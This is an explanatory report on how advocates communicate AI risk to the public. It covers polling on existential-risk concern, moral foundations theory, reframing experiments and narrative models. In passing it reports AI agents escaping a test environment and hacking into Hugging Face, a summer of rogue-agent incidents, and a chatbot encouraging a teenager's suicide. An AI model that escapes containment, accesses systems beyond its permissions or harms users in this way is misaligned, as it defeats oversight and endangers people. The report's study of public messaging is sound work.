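# How advocates talk about AI risk to the wider public: stories, shared values, and whether to lead with existential risk

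## What is an AI risk message, and what does the public already think?

An AI risk message is an attempt to persuade people outside the field that advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and that somebody should act on it. It can be an open letter, a film, a sermon or a conversation between neighbours. The people who send these messages include AI researchers, campaigning charities and former employees of AI companies. Some want to lead with the worst outcome, that AI could wipe out humanity, while others would begin with things people can already see, such as lost jobs or chatbots that harm children. They disagree partly about honesty and partly about what works. Experiments can help with the question of what works, provided it is clear what "works" means, and explaining that requires a few terms.

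### Terms

Anyone who talks about AI has to choose what to stress, and researchers call that choice a *frame*. Many of them start from a 1993 definition by Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication. He wrote that to frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent, so as to promote a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Two speakers can frame the same event differently without either getting a fact wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice. One speaker might call the chatbot a defective product, which blames the company that sold it and suggests liability law as the remedy. Another might present the event as a sign that developers do not understand the systems they build, which suggests that they should slow down.

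A *narrative* is a message told as a story, with characters, a conflict, a sequence of events and an outcome. One example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about a fictional AI company and the systems it builds. A bare estimate of the probability of catastrophe has a frame but is not a narrative.

*Existential risk* means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Such a loss of control could mean a world in which everyone survives but AI systems run everything and nobody can take the power back. *Proximate harms* are harms that people can already see or easily imagine for themselves. The obvious example is losing one's job to software. In a Gallup poll reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete,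 up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

*Salience* is how important people rank an issue against others, which is a different thing from how worried they say they are when a pollster brings it up. A voter who tells an interviewer that AI frightens her, and then votes on the price of groceries, is concerned about AI, but the issue has little salience for her. Campaigners care about the difference because of what it does to policy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that when an issue ranks low with the public, elites and institutions mostly settle it among themselves, and that in the United States this favours the technology lobby. (Two of the paper's authors work at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a stake in the conclusion. The general point about salience is an old one in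 political science.)

*Mobilisation*, finally, means moving people from an opinion to an act, as when the same voter phones her senator's office about an AI bill. Raising her concern, persuading her to support a policy and getting her to call are separate effects, and a message can have one without the other two.

### From open letters to mass audiences

Before 2023, specialists conducted most of the argument about catastrophic AI risk among themselves, with occasional books and news stories for the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, but the leading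 laboratories did not pause. The letter combined several frames, raising propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as the loss of control over civilisation.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, published a much narrower statement. Its single sentence was that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies the current systems. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. By Entman's definition the sentence is only part of a frame, because it identifies a problem and ranks it but includes no cause or remedy. That is probably why people with such different interests could all sign it.

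The organisers of both documents relied on famous signatures and the press to publicise them. The coverage was wide but did not last. Wilson, an advocate who argued on the Effective Altruism Forum for broader outreach, complained that extinction risk had since mostly dropped out of major media, and that journalists had covered the OpenAI board's clash with Altman as a corporate leadership drama. Trippenbach and colleagues add that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches are only a rough measure, since people can worry about something without looking it up, but they give no sign that the two documents stirred the public.

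Advocates then began to address the public directly. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for general readers called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. 80,000 Hours, an organisation best known for career advice, was by 2026 telling readers who could not change jobs to talk candidly to family and friends, send them popular videos, post on social media, and write to, call and visit their elected representatives. This advice aims to mobilise the public, and it assumes that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not yet consider the issue extremely important.

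### How worried people are

US polls fairly support the first half of that view from 80,000 Hours. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents and a round of public warnings, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The share who were very concerned appears to have doubled, but some of the increase must come from the question. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, and it is easier to worry about a 
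possible threat than to worry that AI will actually end the human race.

The figure that advocates quote most readily, that 53% of Americans think AI will destroy humanity, needs similar care. It comes from a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 adults in late October of that year. It combines 20% who called this outcome very likely with 34% who called it somewhat likely (the parts exceed the total because of rounding), while 47% thought it unlikely. But respondents could not answer "not sure". On a nearby question that did offer that option, about whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly good or mostly bad, 13% chose it.

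In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, yet 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it. About a quarter of the sample or more must have called both likely. The two views can be reconciled with some effort, but it seems more plausible that many people were expressing general unease about AI than reporting a forecast. The 53% is decent evidence that most Americans no longer find the idea of AI destroying humanity absurd, but poor evidence that most of them expect it to happen.

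Wording alone can change these results a lot. In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 American adults about several AI issues using the same scale. Its *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) reports that 85% were at least somewhat concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use". *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports 69% for "AI dominating humans", a gap of 16 points among the same respondents in the same week. If anything, GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research from a governance institute, understates the problem when it warns that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing.

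Differences in wording also make it hard to tell whether fear of losing control of AI has been growing or fading. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that it was holding steady, with around 60% of people concerned, although they also mention polls that suggest a decline in concern about AI harms more generally. Their evidence that it is steady is thin, because they compare a British government survey from 2023 with the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which polled a different population. In its press release for that survey, the foundation described a public that was beginning to doubt whether AI was a good thing at all, but that is a judgement about AI's overall value, not about control. The claim that fear is steady is best treated as unconfirmed until someone produces results from the same question put to comparable samples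 at two different times.

Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Its *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) put the "more concerned" share at 50% in June 2025, up from 37% in 2021, and WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds* gives a later Pew figure of 52%. Nearly all of the rise came before mid-2025. Quinnipiac likewise found little change between March and September 2026 in the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (53% in September). General unease may have levelled off even as fear for human survival grew, although the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll from the same September, suggests the opposite.

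Most people worry more about other risks from AI than about extinction. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of the loss of many jobs and 62% of people becoming unable to make decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. An earlier YouGov survey about technology in general found a similar pattern, with 84% concerned about misinformation, 79% about children's development and 41% about a technology ending the human race. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. It is still startling that one adult in three sees a high risk of extinction, but a speaker who opens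 with extinction is starting with a fear that fewer people share than the fear of hacking or unemployment.

More people support broad policy aims than worry about AI. In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press, found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's own account, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. However, respondents don't have to give anything up to agree with any of this.

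Opinion of AI is less negative outside the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites Ipsos surveys in which the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе*, from the Russian-language outlet The Insider, describes a Gallup and Microsoft study of 37 countries that found negative feelings about AI outweighing positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine, though anxiety was also high in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. Most polling and message testing concerns Americans, and an advocate in Jakarta or São Paulo may face an audience with different views.

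### How much it matters to them

None of the questions above required people to compare AI with their other concerns. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, for example, 53% thought AI would probably destroy humanity and 71% were concerned about being able to afford groceries, but respondents didn't have to say which mattered more to them.

In *British public perception of existential risks*, a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. An estimated 9% would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroids. When YouGov offered a list of options in 2023, about 17% picked AI. Elsey and Moss suggest two possible reasons for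 the gap. People may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it on a list, or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly. In the first case, campaigners mainly have to bring the subject up, while in the second they have to make it respectable. The study is now two years old, and it measured what comes to mind as a cause of extinction, which is related to salience but not the same thing.

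Seismic's June 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, but only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

That has probably changed, though no poll here repeats the ranking question that Seismic asked. In June 2026 GZERO Media (2026) reported on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. But the survey covered a different set of countries from Seismic's, and asking about the next five years makes people more likely to pick a technology they expect to grow.

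Chapman University's annual survey of American fears is weaker evidence than its headlines suggest. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, both ahead of climate change. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* gives the percentages as 51.9% and 49.7%, but the margin of error leaves the order from third to tenth place uncertain. Chapman had never asked about AI before, so the survey cannot show a rise in fear of it. Respondents could also say they were afraid of as many things as they liked, and the ranking only compares the totals.

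The best sign that AI is becoming more salient to voters comes from politicians, who have to guess what will decide votes. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll, notes that less than two weeks before the midterm elections of November 2026, AI and data centres had become important topics in the race for governor of Ohio and in Senate races in Ohio and Michigan. It adds that some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from the Trump administration's approach. Much of this attention, however, is on data centres, and about two-thirds of Americans oppose new ones. AI counts as salient to a voter who turns out to stop a data centre in her county, even if she has never thought about extinction.

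The same poll may help explain why worry has been slow to become a priority. While 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, they split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally (50% to 49%). People can believe for years that something is bad for society without acting on it. 80,000 Hours thinks the policies it wants would require AI risk to be the country's first priority, or perhaps its second or third, and concedes that it is not there yet. If an advocate agrees, another poll showing that Americans are worried is of limited use to her. She needs to connect AI to something her listeners already consider a high priority.

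## How does a message start from shared values, and does it persuade?

Advocates usually make that connection with a *shared-values opening*, in which they begin with something the audience already cares about and move from there to the AI risk. An advocate talking to a father at the school gate, for example, could tell him straight away that AI might kill everyone, or she could begin with his wish to know that whatever his children use is safe and bring up extinction a few minutes later. Two campaigning organisations give advice on how to do this, in the Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* and ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public*. Neither organisation cites an experiment to support its advice. The nearest experimental evidence is on a related technique called moral reframing, and almost all of it comes from topics other than AI.

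### From a value to a request

An advocate first has to find out what her listener values, and both organisations tell her to listen before she talks. The Center for AI Safety thinks people's existing complaints about AI will often lead to the subject on their own. Someone who worries about unemployment may be worried about losing control over his own life, which is close to worrying that humanity will lose control over its future. Someone who complains about biased AI may suspect that these systems don't learn what we want them to, which is a central problem in AI safety research. These links help when they are real, but they can be strained. A man who fears for his job may simply want the wages. An advocate who tells him that his true concern is human disempowerment is lecturing him, which the Center for AI Safety warns against.

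Someone writing a leaflet can't question each reader, but she can survey similar people beforehand. In *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers who wanted to persuade American conservatives to wear masks first measured people's values and asked why they avoided masks. Loyalty to America and personal liberty looked like promising values to appeal to, but fairness and the avoidance of harm did not, because people who scored high on the latter two were already more likely to wear a mask. An AI advocate who opens with the value that first drew her to the issue may likewise be appealing to people who already agree with her.

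Next she puts the value into plain words. The value the Center for AI Safety chooses is that everyone wants new technology to be reliable and beneficial, and nobody wants a car that blows up. It also recommends replacing "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control", and "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes". Plain words can be blunter, as "human extinction" is. *How to Talk About AI Safety*, the Center's shorter version of the advice, suggests the gentler phrases "very advanced AI" and "keeping it under control".

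The advocate then has to show how advanced AI bears on the shared value, usually with a comparison or a real incident. ControlAI suggests bridges and aircraft, which we inspect closely because a failure could cost lives. AI systems already make decisions in hospitals and power grids, and a fault in an advanced system could do far more damage than the collapse of one bridge. The comparison helps because the listener already accepts that dangerous things need testing, and only has to agree that this applies to AI. ControlAI also offers a comparison with nuclear power, whose early scientists had to design containment and cooling before anyone switched a reactor on. This comparison suits existential risk better because a city can rebuild a bridge, while the argument about existential risk depends on there being no second attempt.

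Comparisons with ordinary engineering can also mislead. *Reframing the AI Risk*, an early proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommended describing AI as software that nobody has properly audited, because talk of superintelligence struck outsiders as science fiction. One reader replied that the word "bugs" is dangerously misleading because it implies that developers know what they want the system to do and need only program it more carefully, when its behaviour comes from a training process they don't fully understand. Comparing AI to a bridge has the same problem, since an engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear. But an advocate can use this difference to argue for inspecting AI, since we inspect bridges even though engineers understand them well.

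She names the larger risk only after this. The Center for AI Safety does it in two sentences, saying that many experts believe we will soon create AIs far smarter and more powerful than humans, and that there is a good chance we won't be able to control what they do. It calls the move from today's incidents to future systems a small step, which seems optimistic. One of the incidents it suggests mentioning is a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself. To expect a permanent loss of human control, a listener has to accept that AI will become far more capable, that it will act against human interests and that nobody will manage to stop it. He can believe none of these things and still agree that the chatbot is a defective and horrible product.

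Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the US research firm ran in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women listened to a script and turned a dial to register their reactions. The script moved from present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to catastrophic risks and then to regulation. In July the firm tried to make the catastrophic risks believable by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August it replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard the story, many were horrified, and they no longer saw the future risks as scaremongering.

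This is some evidence against ControlAI's suggestion to answer a sceptic by pointing out that the heads of AI companies are worried too. It isn't strong evidence, because Engagious gives no participant numbers or scores and changed other parts of the script between rounds. The groups also don't establish that present problems make a better opening than extinction, since the firm seems to have put present problems first both times. The most awkward result for advocates is that participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate who only wants agreement with a particular rule may be able to leave extinction out, though her supporter then wouldn't know what the rule is mainly for.

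The last step is a request. The Center for AI Safety warns speakers not to leave people without hope, and suggests telling them they can write to their representatives and let politicians know they will vote on the issue. ControlAI wants specific proposals, presented as the same burden of proof that other high-risk engineering already carries. Engagious' groups support the advice to be specific. Conservatives in them distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted particular measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents or have a way to switch an AI off in a crisis.

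For the father at the school gate, the whole sequence might sound something like this (it is an illustration, and nobody has tested it):

> You wouldn't put your kids on a fairground ride if the owner got to decide who inspected it. AI companies more or less get to decide who inspects their systems. A lot of the people who study these systems think later ones could get out of human control, and some think we could all die. I want the law to require independent testing before a company releases one, and I've written to our senator about it. Would you write too?

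ControlAI campaigns openly on extinction, and its guide to talking about the existential risk of AI includes stark quotations, such as Altman's remark that the bad case is "lights out for all of us". It is a little surprising, then, that ControlAI advises people to start a conversation with what AI can do today, go on to near-term concerns and bring in longer-term risks last. Whether it is honest to hold back one's main reason, for a few minutes or for good, is a separate question.

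One of ControlAI's sample openings also shows how easily a speaker can mistake her own values for shared ones. It begins by reminding the listener that climate change became an existential threat because we developed powerful technologies without fully understanding them. This could work well on an environmentalist, but it would start an argument about climate change with someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

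### What moral foundations theory adds

Almost everyone wants technology to be reliable, but hardly anyone feels strongly enough about reliability to protest for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed moral foundations theory to list the moral concerns that people do feel strongly about. The list originally had five entries, and researchers have often added liberty as a sixth. *MM-MoralBench* (2024), a paper on testing the moral judgement of AI models, gives short definitions.

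*Care* is concern for the vulnerable, which the theory traces to the need to look after children. *Fairness* is about reciprocity and just treatment. *Loyalty* means standing by one's group, so betrayal is a serious wrong. *Authority* covers respect for leaders, institutions and one's place in a hierarchy. *Sanctity*, which many researchers call purity, means keeping the body and sacred things free of contamination. It appears in rules about food and sex, and violations often disgust people. *Liberty* is resentment of anyone who tries to dominate others.

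Researchers measure these concerns with a questionnaire in which people rate statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Political Bias in LLMs* (2024) reprints some of the statements. One for care is that compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue. One for loyalty is "I am proud of my country's history", and one for sanctity is that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. A person's score for each foundation is the average of six answers.

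In 2009 Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that American liberals endorse care and fairness more than conservatives, while conservatives endorse loyalty, authority and sanctity more than liberals. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* points out that conservatives endorse all five foundations about evenly, while liberals' scores are lopsided. The data therefore don't support the cruder claim that conservatives don't much care about harm. An argument from care should appeal to both groups, but an argument from authority may not persuade liberals.

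The theory suggests a way to rewrite a message for different listeners. For example, advocates might ask that AI companies be required to let independent testers examine their most powerful systems before release. The versions below illustrate how that request might sound in the terms of each foundation, though no one has tested these versions.

- Care: "You wouldn't give a child a medicine that only its manufacturer had tried. Independent testers should check powerful AI systems before they reach our kids."
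- Fairness: "The woman who runs the corner café has to let the health inspector in. The richest companies in the world should have to let independent testers in before they release a new AI."
- Loyalty: "We all depend on the same hospitals, banks and power lines, and we owe it to each other to protect them. No company should release an AI that could attack them until independent testers have checked it."
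- Authority: "A pilot answers to air traffic control. AI companies should answer to somebody too, and wait for independent inspectors to sign off a system before they release it."
- Sanctity: "Human life is not material for an experiment. Before a company releases a machine that could degrade it or end it, independent testers should examine that machine."
- Liberty: "A few executives are deciding what kind of machines the rest of us have to live with, and nobody elected them. Independent testing before release would put a check on their power."

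Each version makes the same request but describes the problem differently. The fairness and liberty versions blame powerful companies, while the loyalty version is mostly about a threat to the country and could easily lead to a different remedy. A patriotic listener might conclude that his country should build the most powerful AI first. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. The liberty version could also turn listeners against regulation, because someone who resents domination may resent a government inspector as much as a chief executive. Only the sanctity version comes near existential risk. The other five would suit a campaign about product safety or corporate power, so an advocate who wants her listener to know about extinction still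 has to mention it explicitly.

### Experiments on moral reframing

*Moral reframing* means arguing for a position from the audience's moral values rather than the speaker's own. It overlaps with a shared-values opening, where the Center for AI Safety asks people to start from a value that they and their listeners both hold. In moral reframing, though, the speaker may care little about the value, and may build the whole case on it instead of just the opening.

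The research began when Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, asked why American liberals cared so much more about the environment than conservatives did. They suspected that conservatives kept hearing the argument in liberal terms. They had people rate the moral content of 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces, and harm and care was the strongest theme in both. They then recruited 308 people through the classified ads site Craigslist and gave each person one of three texts at random. One described the harm and destruction humans cause to the environment and the need to protect it. Another described how polluted and contaminated the environment had become and the need to purify it, with pictures of a forest full of rubbish and a person drinking dirty water. The third was a history of neckties.

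Conservatives who read the purity text scored 0.60 points higher on a scale of pro-environmental attitudes than those who read about harm, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Their support for environmental laws was also higher, by 0.56 and 0.29 points, though the 0.29-point difference was not quite statistically significant. The purity text made no difference to liberals' attitudes. Among people who read it, liberals and conservatives no longer differed significantly on attitudes or legislation, though they still differed in their belief in global warming.

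The study's results for "more conservative" people are estimates for someone who scored about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), only slightly to the right of the midpoint. That score is one standard deviation above the participants' average of 3.06. The study suggests that appeals to purity can persuade people near the political centre in a mostly liberal sample, but it provides little evidence about committed conservatives.

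Feinberg and Willer's *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) extended the method to four other disputes and tested it on liberals as well as conservatives. Participants read a short opinion piece and then rated their support for the policy from 1 to 5.

| Position argued for | People analysed | Reframed argument | Effect on the target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal health care | 258 | Purity: uninsured people mean more disease | Conservatives 0.38 points more favourable to Obamacare than after a fairness argument; 0.26 more favourable to universal health care in general (not quite significant) |
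| High military spending | 306 | Fairness: the military helps disadvantaged people get ahead | Liberals 0.52 points more favourable than after an argument from loyalty and authority |
| Same-sex marriage | 261 | Loyalty: same-sex couples are proud, patriotic Americans | Conservatives 0.58 points more favourable than after a fairness argument, and 0.52 more than after a neutral text |
| English as the official language | 278 | Fairness: immigrants would find better jobs and face less discrimination | Liberals 0.42 points more favourable than after a neutral text |

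Half a point on a five-point scale would be a large effect for one short article, but the experiments are small and the estimates imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the loyalty argument against the neutral text runs from 0.02 to 1.02 points, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero. The "conservatives" are again moderate, at about 5 or below on the seven-point scale.

In the marriage experiment, liberals who read the loyalty argument were 0.44 points less supportive than liberals who read the fairness argument. An advocate can choose her argument to suit the listener in a conversation, but a television advertisement also reaches people whom the chosen value puts off.

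Most of the published experiments since then report some success, but there are notable exceptions. *Green and Good?* (2024) tested five moral frames in climate messages on 715 American adults. The researchers registered their design in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favourable result afterwards. They found no evidence that matching the frame to a reader's own moral foundations made the message seem more effective or raised support for climate policy, but a mismatched frame did make the message seem less effective. If that is right, the practical lesson is more modest than the one from 2013, because advocates gain little by searching for the perfect value, though they can lose something by choosing a bad one.

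Results elsewhere are mixed. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* reports two studies of the 2016 US presidential candidates and concludes that reframing can work. In the second study, however, the predicted interaction, in which the more persuasive argument depends on the reader's politics, was not significant on two of three measures and was marginal on the third. In *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, which dealt with refugees, arguments from care and fairness made people more willing to vote for a pro-refugee candidate but had no such effect on worry about refugee numbers or views of refugee policy. No moral frame changed what people did, which matters for advocates who want people to call a senator's office.

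No published experiment appears to have tested moral reframing on a warning about AI. The closest research tested arguments in favour of AI. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) found that more conservative Americans trusted AI slightly less with serious tasks such as driving a car. Castelo and Ward then tried to make conservatives more favourable to AI in healthcare. In one experiment, 368 people read either a purity argument, that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, or a fairness argument, that it would give people more equal access to good care. Conservatives responded about equally to the two, while liberals liked the purity argument less. A follow-up with 188 conservatives added appeals to patriotism and American tradition to the purity argument. Average support was 6.23 after this text and 6.26 after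 one based on fairness and care, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations.

The two arguments had almost the same effect, but a sample of this size can't exclude a difference of up to roughly 0.3 standard deviations either way. There was also no neutral text for comparison, so both arguments may have worked equally well or equally badly. The implications for messages about AI risk are harder to judge, because Castelo and Ward were arguing against conservatives' existing wariness of AI, whereas someone warning about AI would be agreeing with it. If conservatives are still a little more suspicious of AI than liberals are, an advocate may not need a specially conservative argument to get them to listen. In this respect AI is unlike the environment, where conservatives' lack of concern was the reason for trying moral reframing.

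### Objections

Some critics think the theory behind moral reframing is weak. The questionnaire is easy to criticize because it measures "loyalty" partly by pride in one's country's history, which may be a moral concern but is also close to a political opinion. Conservatives' higher loyalty scores therefore partly reflect their politics. *The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, raises the question of why reframing seems to work if the evidence for cultural differences in morality is poor and the theoretical argument for reframing is flawed.

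Feinberg and Willer have a partial answer. In the experiment on official English, they measured how strongly each person endorsed fairness instead of inferring it from the person's politics. The fairness argument moved people who endorsed fairness strongly by 0.48 points and had no significant effect on those who didn't, as the theory predicts. But they had also suggested in 2013 that conservative readers might have taken the author of the purity text for a fellow conservative. If so, reframing could work even if the list of foundations is wrong, because readers would mainly use the moral language to judge whose side the speaker is on. This would also help explain why reframing failed with AI in healthcare. Castelo and Ward wonder whether their texts would have done better coming from a trusted conservative source than from university researchers in an online survey.

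*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* makes a narrower criticism of the 2015 experiments, which is that the researchers never properly considered whether conservatives might also respond to care and fairness. Conservatives do endorse both, so a better argument from care might have moved them as far as an argument from purity. One text about harm performing badly is not much evidence about all such texts. This is fairly good news for AI advocates, because they can appeal to concern for children without having to reframe it for most audiences.

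The effects may also fade. Feinberg and Willer measured opinions minutes after people had read the text, with nobody arguing the other side, but an advocate needs listeners to still hold the view at the next election. The best evidence that effects can last comes from a recycling experiment by Blair Kidwell and colleagues, which Feinberg and Willer cite. Appeals to loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle, and the effect persisted over 14 weeks. But recycling is a household habit, which is very different from a lasting opinion about AI regulation.

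A further difficulty, peculiar to AI, is that some people don't want it even if it works. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a study in which a majority of Americans who opposed AI said their views would not change even if it proved safe and beneficial. The Center for AI Safety assumes that people want AI to work well, and ControlAI suggests a positive vision in which careful development leads to cures for diseases. An advocate who promises these opponents of AI a safer product has misjudged what they value. They might still support independent testing as a way of slowing the companies down, but talk of cures is unlikely to persuade them. Engagious' groups did not believe many of the claims about health and longevity in a pro-AI script.

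Most people are bad at arguing from the other side's values. "Moral reframing is not intuitive to people," Willer told Stanford News (2015). He and Feinberg asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered them the chance of a $50 bonus if it worked. Only 9% appealed to conservative values, while 34% wrote something that contradicted those values. Of 84 conservatives asked to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, 8% appealed to liberal values.

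Part of the trouble is that advocates can be reluctant to use moral language associated with the other side. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* describes experiments in which liberals were much less willing to support a message against separating migrant families when it used the language of loyalty, authority and sanctity. Conservatives mostly didn't mind which moral language their own side's message used. An AI researcher who thinks in terms of expected harm might be similarly uncomfortable appealing to the sacredness of human life, and a listener could probably tell.

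Training may help advocates who struggle to reframe arguments. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) studied an educational application that teaches people about other groups' ethical concerns and is meant to develop skills including moral reframing. A simpler option is to have someone else write the argument. When Feinberg and Willer showed people a typical argument and a reframed one, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives correctly picked the reframed one as more persuasive to the other side, and most of those who did were willing to use it. An advocate who can't write a convincing appeal to loyalty can still recognise one, and she probably knows a veteran or a churchgoer who could write one sincerely.

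## How are stories about AI risk built, and do they work?

Engagious' focus groups took the Hugging Face break-in more seriously than warnings from famous people. The warnings were opinions about the future, while the break-in was a story in which someone's actions had consequences. It was also real and recent, which may have mattered more. Advocates often advise each other to tell more stories. Knowing what a persuasive story consists of helps in judging that advice, because two people can describe the same event truthfully and leave their listeners wanting different laws.

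### What goes into a story

The political scientists Michael Jones and Mark McBeth proposed the Narrative Policy Framework in 2010 to study the stories people tell when they argue about policy. It divides a story into four parts. The *setting* is the time and place, and the laws and facts that the teller takes for granted. The *characters* are usually victims, who suffer harm, villains, who cause it, and heroes, who fix it or promise to. The *plot* connects them in time and shows what caused what. The *moral* is the policy the teller wants.

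Suppose a city lets an AI system dispatch its ambulances. The company that sold the system skipped the trials, the system sends an ambulance to the wrong side of the river, and a man dies while a dispatcher who had warned her bosses tries to take over by hand. The setting is a city that has handed an emergency service to an AI system, in a country with no law requiring trials. The man is the victim, the company is the villain and the dispatcher is the hero. In this plot, the man dies because the company skipped the trials, so the moral is that the law should require them. If the teller changes only the plot, so that he dies because the city had too few ambulances, the moral becomes that the city should fund more of them.

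Jones later ran an experiment with stories about climate change and found that the hero mattered most. The more readers liked the hero, the more readily they accepted the story's account of the risk and its policies. This is a problem for people who write about AI risk, because their stories tend to have many villains and hardly any heroes.

Marshall Ganz, who organised farm workers in California before he taught at Harvard, developed *public narrative*, a three-part model for speakers rather than researchers. In the story of self, the speaker describes a choice she made when she faced something hard, so that listeners learn why she cares. The story of us is about experiences and values she shares with them. In the story of now, she tells them what threatens those values and what they can do about it today. Ganz wants listeners to end up with a choice of their own, whereas Jones and McBeth's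 framework can also describe a story in which the audience only watches.

*Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* is an example of how a story of self can work in this field. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The writer joined it after nineteen years as a teacher, and describes struggling daily against apathy in the classroom, overcoming it more often with practice, and then facing apathy again in the work at MIRI. The writer also admits that MIRI's staff disagree about using such personal material. Many intellectuals assume that nobody can be impartial about a subject they have feelings about, so a speaker who wins over parents by moving them may put off scientists.

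A resignation is almost a story of self already. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were racing to build something that could destroy the human race. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* points out that this reached the national news even though Hinton had left Google over similar fears in 2023 and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024. Surveys showing that many AI researchers took extinction seriously had also been public for years. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* includes figures from David Shor, a political data analyst, who found that the salience of AI rose as much in about a week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime.

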